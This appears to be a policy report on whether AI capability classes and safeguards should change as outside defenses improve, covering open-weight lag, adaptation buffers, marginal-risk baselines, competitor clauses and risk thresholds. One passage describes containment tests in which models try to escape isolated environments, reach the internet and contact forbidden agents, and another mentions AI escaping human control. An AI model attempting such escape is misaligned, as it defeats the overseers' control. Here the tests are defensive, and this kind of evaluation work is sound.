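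Even a high rate of repair might not be enough. Imagine a system with ten flaws that a model could find, any one of which would let an attacker in. If defenders fix each flaw with a probability of 90%, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

At 99%, it falls to about 10%. Patching, like DNA screening, therefore provides much of its benefit only when coverage is nearly complete. This may be why AISI emphasizes basics such as regular security updates and access controls, which also help against attackers who don't use AI.

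### How quickly the baseline moves

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Once such a model can do what an older, restricted model does, restricting the older model prevents much less harm.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It compares them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

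In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Its overall score on the index was 151.6, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. In the trial with novices, the AI group could use GPT-5 during the last weeks. If researchers repeated the trial today and let the control group use all free public tools, that group would have help comparable to what the AI group had in 2025.

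How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. A general index also can't show when open-weight models will match closed ones at a specific dangerous task. But even if the true lag were eight months, the baseline would change faster than most laws and vaccines can be put in place.

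In the opening example, safeguards might keep attackers from using the model at first, so their chance of success would stay at 2%. When an open-weight model offered the same help a few months later, their chance would rise to 6%, and the original model's added risk would fall to zero. A developer that compared its model only with current tools could then conclude that its safeguards were no longer needed. The safeguards would prevent little by then, but the public would face three times the original risk. Defenses elsewhere would have to improve to bring that risk back down.

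### Adaptation buffers

Such improvements can be made during the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, which AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced AI by concentrating on the few companies able to pay for it, but that keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists is harder because the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling. The government would have to monitor more and more people, and the monitoring would become more invasive and less effective. She therefore rejects permanent restriction as a strategy but supports delaying the spread of dangerous abilities to gain time.

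Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had explained why the cost falls. They described a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts that money into computing operations and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. They reported that chips for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while advances in image recognition halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together these rates halve the cost roughly every six and a half months, or by a factor of about 160 over four years. That is close to their real example, an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

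These improvements let more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let those who already spend the most reach a higher level than before, which is called the performance effect. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies and spread later. Pilz and colleagues call the interval a "critical period" and urge governments to use it to prepare. They also warn that publishing a model's weights can end the period early, and that biology may favor attackers even when defenders have better models.

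Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, then considered what people should do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability while holding fixed both the ability and how widely it has spread. This is the same question as how a fixed model's effective hazard can change. They divide the possible measures into three groups:

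| Measure | What it does | Example in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Screening DNA orders |
| Defense | Makes harmful use less likely to succeed | Vaccinating people in advance |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after the first harm | Treating patients and containing an outbreak |

The biological examples are this report's own. They show how closely this framework resembles WHO's criteria for risk groups, which also include prevention and treatment. But those criteria have no real equivalent of avoidance, because they concern laboratory work, in which people already possess the microbe.

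According to Toner, there are two ways to lengthen an adaptation buffer. Developers can delay the release of open-weight models with new dangerous abilities, or researchers can forecast those abilities earlier. If tests gave a year's warning before the first model reached a dangerous level, and open-weight models caught up four months after that, defenders would have about sixteen months to prepare.

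That could be enough to fix many software flaws, but it is short for other defenses. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, which might leave hardly any buffer. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience with that.

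In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. The trial that summer suggests that the models of the time gave novices only modest practical help, so she may have been early, but her strategy depends on early warning. Defenders have made limited use of the warning so far. She had suggested DNA screening, among other measures, and in June 2026 IFP still described voluntary screening as inadequate and called for governments to make it mandatory.

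## Whether AI levels should change when defenses change

Better defenses can reduce the harm that people could do with an unchanged AI model. The case for changing its safeguards as well is short:

1. Safeguards exist to limit harm.
2. How much harm a model could do depends on its surroundings.
3. So safeguards should change when the surroundings change.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second fits the three-stage example, in which tighter control of materials cut the model's added risk fivefold. Anthropic's chief executive also accepts a version of the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it (Amodei, 2026).

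However, this conclusion is about safeguards, not levels. In an if-then scheme, the level determines the safeguards directly, so the safeguards can change with the surroundings only if the level does too. A biosafety committee, by contrast, can adjust precautions without changing the risk group. The argument therefore supports changing a model's level only where no one makes a separate decision about safeguards after the level is assigned. It also assumes that someone can measure the surroundings well enough to act on them.

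Weak defenses are also a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that in November the company decided to train frontier models without live internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. This safeguard therefore already depends in part on internet security, a condition outside OpenAI.

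### Where the comparison with pathogens is weakest

WHO lets each country classify a microbe for its own conditions, which makes sense because an escape starts in one place. But people can use an AI model from almost anywhere against targets almost anywhere. Suppose there are 100 hospital networks, and attackers using a certain model succeed in half their attacks. Then 95 of the networks improve their security, and attacks on those succeed only 1% of the time. Attackers who choose at random now succeed about 3.5% of the time, but attackers who look for the five weakest networks still succeed half the time.

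Whether the weakest networks should determine the level depends on the harm. If each network is small, attackers who tried all 100 would now take down three or four instead of 50, which is a real improvement. If one network controlled a country's emergency services, or if the harm could spread like an epidemic, a single weak point could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A level can still take defenses into account in those cases, but it has to assume the defenses of the least protected place that matters, because an average would be misleading.

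Microbes can evolve resistance to drugs, but people who misuse a model can also learn about a defense and deliberately switch methods. Suppose attackers have two methods, one that works 40% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. If a new defense cuts the better method's success rate tenfold, to 4%, the attackers can switch to the other method, so their chance of success falls only from 40% to 30%.

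A developer can allow for this by counting only the protection that remains after attackers have switched methods. OpenAI already tests its models' capabilities as a determined attacker would, and it now tests its own containment the same way, by having teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolated environments, reach the internet and contact agents they are not supposed to contact. Outside defenses could face similar tests. Some of these defenses are also hard to avoid by switching methods. For example, a vaccine protects people however the virus reaches them.

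The evidence for vaccines is usually better than the evidence for social defenses. Researchers could randomly assign groups of people in Guinea to immediate or delayed Ebola vaccination, but nobody can run such a trial with biological attacks on cities. Biologists don't always have trials either, though. The tick-borne encephalitis vaccine has never had an efficacy trial, and NIH lowered the class of SARS-CoV-2 after a review of many kinds of evidence.

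Mock attacks can fill part of this gap, but it takes a lot of them to show that a defense is very reliable. If the true success rate of attacks were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A defender needs to see about 300 mock attacks fail in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would succeed. Even then, the result applies only to real attacks that resemble the mock ones. This is a good reason to lower levels slowly, though it doesn't show that a developer should never lower them.

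The hardest difference to address is that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. If a developer lowers a model's level, publishes the weights and then finds that the defenses were weaker than it thought, raising the level again won't help. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm a model might do later. Users can train the model further in ways that weaken its safety protections. The framework proposes explicit triggers for testing again, so defenders would at least learn if the danger had grown.

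If a developer lowers a level by mistake, it can restore the safeguards on a model that it keeps on its own servers. If noticing the problem and fixing it took 30 days, the public would be exposed for that long. If the weights had been published, people might still be using the model five years later, about 60 times as long. A lowered level could therefore justify relaxing safeguards that the developer can restore, but publishing the weights would need much stronger evidence. OpenAI already treats the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new review. Biology has a milder version of this problem, because NIH can move a virus back to a higher class, but that wouldn't undo an escape that happened in the meantime.

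### Marginal risk

Developers who want to take the surroundings into account often ask about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for models with published weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps, which are roughly as follows:

1. Specify the threat, including who might cause harm and how.
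2. Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Analyze how difficult it would be to defend against this added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The separate steps for existing risk and existing defenses are useful because the two can change independently. For example, a search engine that answers more questions raises the existing risk, and a better spam filter improves the existing defenses.

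Kapoor and colleagues warn that existing defenses may not be enough. They give the example of the police, who may not have the resources to deal with a flood of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also point out that people can introduce new defenses or improve old ones when a new risk appears, sometimes with the help of open models. An assessment should therefore anticipate how defenses will change. This is difficult because a developer could use an optimistic forecast to justify almost any release.

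Judged by the framework, earlier research on the dangers of open models often lacked sufficient evidence. This problem has persisted. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and with models whose weights are private.

### Which baseline to use

Marginal risk has no single value, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a severe attack this year is 6% if a company releases its new model. The company could describe the same release in three ways:

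| Baseline | Chance of an attack at the baseline | Risk the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 4 percentage points |
| AI models of 2023 | 3% | 3 points |
| Competitors' current models | 5.5% | 0.5 points |

These figures are all correct. The bottom row shows the company how much it would achieve by withholding this one model, while the top row shows the public how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021, regardless of who is responsible.

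Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines. For instance, to decide whether to publish a model's weights, one could compare publication with offering the same model only through the developer's servers. That comparison has to include failures of the developer's safeguards, because users sometimes get around them. Leaving those failures out would make the restricted release look safer than it is and overstate the marginal risk of publication.

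The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI developers, describes a choice between static historical standards and assessments of marginal risk. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools is a static standard.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers use different baselines, whereas more mature industries assess inherent and residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Neither requires a comparison with competitors.

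OpenAI partly follows this pattern. It keeps its ratings separate from its safeguards, but its review of other companies' models before a release reintroduces the comparison with competitors.

### When every developer compares itself with the others

Comparing each model with its competitors can hide a risk that the companies create together. Suppose three companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. The chance of an attack is 2% with none of the models available and 6% with one or more. Each company can correctly calculate that its model's marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing it would leave the chance at 6%, even though the three models together have added 4 percentage points.

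The calculation correctly shows that one company would achieve nothing by acting alone, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable or that nobody is responsible for it. A regulator could remove the 4 points by restricting all three models, or the companies could do so by agreeing to restrict them.

Each company could also be wrong about its competitors. If their models are slightly weaker or better protected than it assumed, its own release adds risk after all. Companies have an incentive to make this mistake, because it supports a release they already want.

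It would help if companies also had to report the total risk. Anthropic's current policy commits it to acknowledging in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's contribution is relatively small given other developers' models. Under such a rule, all three companies in the example would have to publish the 6% as well as the zero. Governments could then see the total risk, although reporting it wouldn't lower it.

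### The competitor clauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have planned for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim.

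The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could meet it even if the public had become much less safe. Once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, relaxing OpenAI's own may add little risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is a better limit on a race. If every developer adopted it, none could justify matching another's weaker safeguards. But if one developer had no such rule, the others could still lower their safeguards to just above that developer's.

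If OpenAI used the clause, it would adjust the safeguards it requires but not the model's class, so a Critical model would still be rated Critical. This is better than lowering the rating, because outsiders could see that a dangerous model now had weaker protection.

Anthropic went further with Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. This version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. In May 2025, Anthropic had still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risks acceptable.

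Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting alone even though all would gain by acting together. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

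Its remaining commitments depend on the competition. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
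| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover the situation that motivated the change, a race against a careless competitor with an equally capable model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases it hasn't listed, but that is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause.

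If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in that justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

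The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with arguments that it judges reasonable itself, though he credited it with honesty. The person who led the rewrite of the policy defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that it had been easy to believe Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

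Anthropic has since slowed down by choice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait fits the argument that a company acting alone will do less than it thinks everyone should. The delays show that a company can be more careful than its written commitments require, but outsiders can't rely on that happening again.

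OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses apply when competitors are as dangerous as they are, not when society is better protected. A careless competitor can make a company's safeguards less useful while the public becomes less safe, whereas a vaccine or widespread software repairs can make those safeguards less necessary by making the public safer. Better defenses are therefore the better reason to relax safeguards, yet neither company has a procedure for responding to them comparable to its detailed procedures for careless competitors. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its periodic review of which dangers to track.

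### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer could instead start with the amount of risk it is willing to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds. It argues that developers can use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, because capabilities are a key source of risk and are easier to evaluate than risk itself.

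Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose N groups a year try to carry out a severe attack, a model gives each a chance c of getting as far as a working attack, and outside defenses fail to stop that attack with probability d. The expected number of severe attacks each year is

N × c × d.

If 20 groups try each year, defenses fail half the time and society will accept at most 0.01 attacks a year (one per century), then c can be at most

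0.01 / (20 × 0.5) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If defenses improve and their failure rate falls from 50% to 5%, the limit on c rises from 0.1% to 1%. The capability threshold is then ten times higher, even though the accepted risk hasn't changed. If twice as many groups try, the capability threshold falls by half. A fixed risk threshold therefore implies a capability threshold that changes with conditions such as the quality of defenses and the number of groups that try.

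The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows N or d very well. If the true failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the capability threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten before anyone tests the model. This uncertainty is a good reason to use capability thresholds for everyday decisions and revisit the risk estimate behind them only occasionally. It is also a reason to publish the estimate, because otherwise outsiders can't tell what would justify a new threshold.

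Later frameworks combine capability thresholds and remaining risk in different ways. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps how they could come about and then sets its thresholds, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which identify models that could be extremely harmful without further safeguards, from thresholds for deciding whether a developer can deploy or keep training such a model once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover both remaining risk and capability thresholds.

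There is still no standard method. Ziosi and colleagues list the use of capability thresholds as a proxy for risk among the unresolved problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, and in how large a buffer they leave between test results and a threshold.

### Three ways to classify the same model

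Suppose a developer tests a model against 20 widely used, well-protected programs and rates it Critical if it can break into at least 10 without human help. In August, early results suggest that it might reach that threshold. In September, it breaks into 14. Defenders then repair many of the flaws, and in March the same model can break into only 4 of the updated programs, but 30% of computers still run the old versions.

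This resembles the start of Astra's history, in which OpenAI moved from suspicion in August to a confirmed rating in September. The repairs and the March test are invented.

One design keeps the capability class fixed and assesses conditions separately, so that changes in the model aren't confused with changes in the world. The developer always rates the model against the September versions of the programs, so it stays Critical whatever defenders do. If a separate assessment in March shows that attacks have become harder, the assessors can recommend lighter safeguards. This resembles using WHO's 2020 method for choosing laboratory precautions alongside a national list of risk groups.

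The fixed test becomes less useful over time, though, because later models will probably all be able to break into the software of September 2026. Almost every new model will then be Critical, and developers will no longer be able to use the class to identify which ones need the most attention. The important decisions would depend on the separate assessment, which leaves more to the developer's judgment. Legal rules based on the amount of computing used in training have a similar problem, because repairing outside software doesn't change that amount. OpenAI uses such a measure in its framework for legal duties but not in its Preparedness Framework.

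Another design includes the date and the assumed defenses in the class. For example, a model rated "Critical against software of September 2026" might later be rated "High against fully updated software of March 2027". A hospital that runs old software can see that the March rating doesn't apply to it. The developer can also test newer models under the September conditions.

The label works only if people keep the qualifier. They shortened "a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards" to "an ASL-3 model", and they would probably shorten "High against fully updated software" to "High". Readers could then think the danger had fallen for everyone, including people who hadn't installed the updates. OpenAI avoids some of this problem by naming the conditions behind its rule against live internet access in training, but it doesn't say how much those conditions would have to improve before it lifted the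 rule.

Under a third design, the developer raises the class on suspicion and lowers it only on tested evidence. The model becomes Critical in August, when the developer can't rule that class out. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra, but it raised the safeguards first and the class later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "preliminary evidence" as one of two developments that made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

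Under this design, an announcement that defenders had repaired the flaws wouldn't lower the class. Neither would the March test by itself, because it covers only updated programs. On a computer chosen at random, the model could break into an average of

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 7 of the 20 programs,

which is below the threshold of 10. But an attacker who looks for old versions can still break into 14. The class should therefore stay at Critical until more people install the updates, or until tests show that other defenses protect those who don't.

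| Event | Fixed class, separate assessment | Class with a date and assumed defenses | Raised on suspicion, lowered on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: early warning | Not yet Critical | Not yet Critical | Critical |
| September: tests confirm it | Critical | Critical against September software | Critical |
| Winter: defenders publish repairs | Critical | September label, now out of date | Critical |
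| March: retest on updated software | Critical, perhaps with lighter safeguards | High against updated software | Critical, because many computers lack the repairs |

A rule that treats raising and lowering so differently may seem biased, but it follows from unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous enough for the higher class. If it is and the developer uses the lower class, the cost is L. If it isn't and the developer uses the higher class, the cost is H. The lower class has the smaller expected cost only if

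pL < (1 − p)H, which means p < H / (H + L).

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the developer should use the higher class whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, and the lower class only when it is below. A plausible suspicion is therefore enough to justify raising the class, while lowering it takes a lot of evidence.

Precautions take resources, however. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. Cautious classes can also persist when nobody reconsiders them. Decades after antibiotics became available, NIH still had *Orientia* bacteria in risk group 3. A developer that lowers a model's class only on evidence from tests should therefore have to run those tests on a schedule, so that the model doesn't stay Critical simply because nobody has checked.

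A developer could combine these designs by keeping a fixed class for the model, dating the assessment of outside defenses, and relaxing safeguards only after tests that include poorly defended targets. In the example, the developer would permanently record that the model could break into 14 programs in September, and in March it would not relax safeguards for users who might attack unpatched computers. It could still relax measures that it could quickly restore, such as limits on trusted security staff who use the model to find flaws in their own software.

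Each design requires someone to notice when outside conditions change. OpenAI lists several events that can prompt a new review, including new frontier models, unexpectedly large gains in capability and changes in how it deploys a model, but it doesn't list changes in outside defenses. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and includes any factors that matter to its analysis. It would therefore have a regular chance to consider a large number of new repairs, or a failure to install them.
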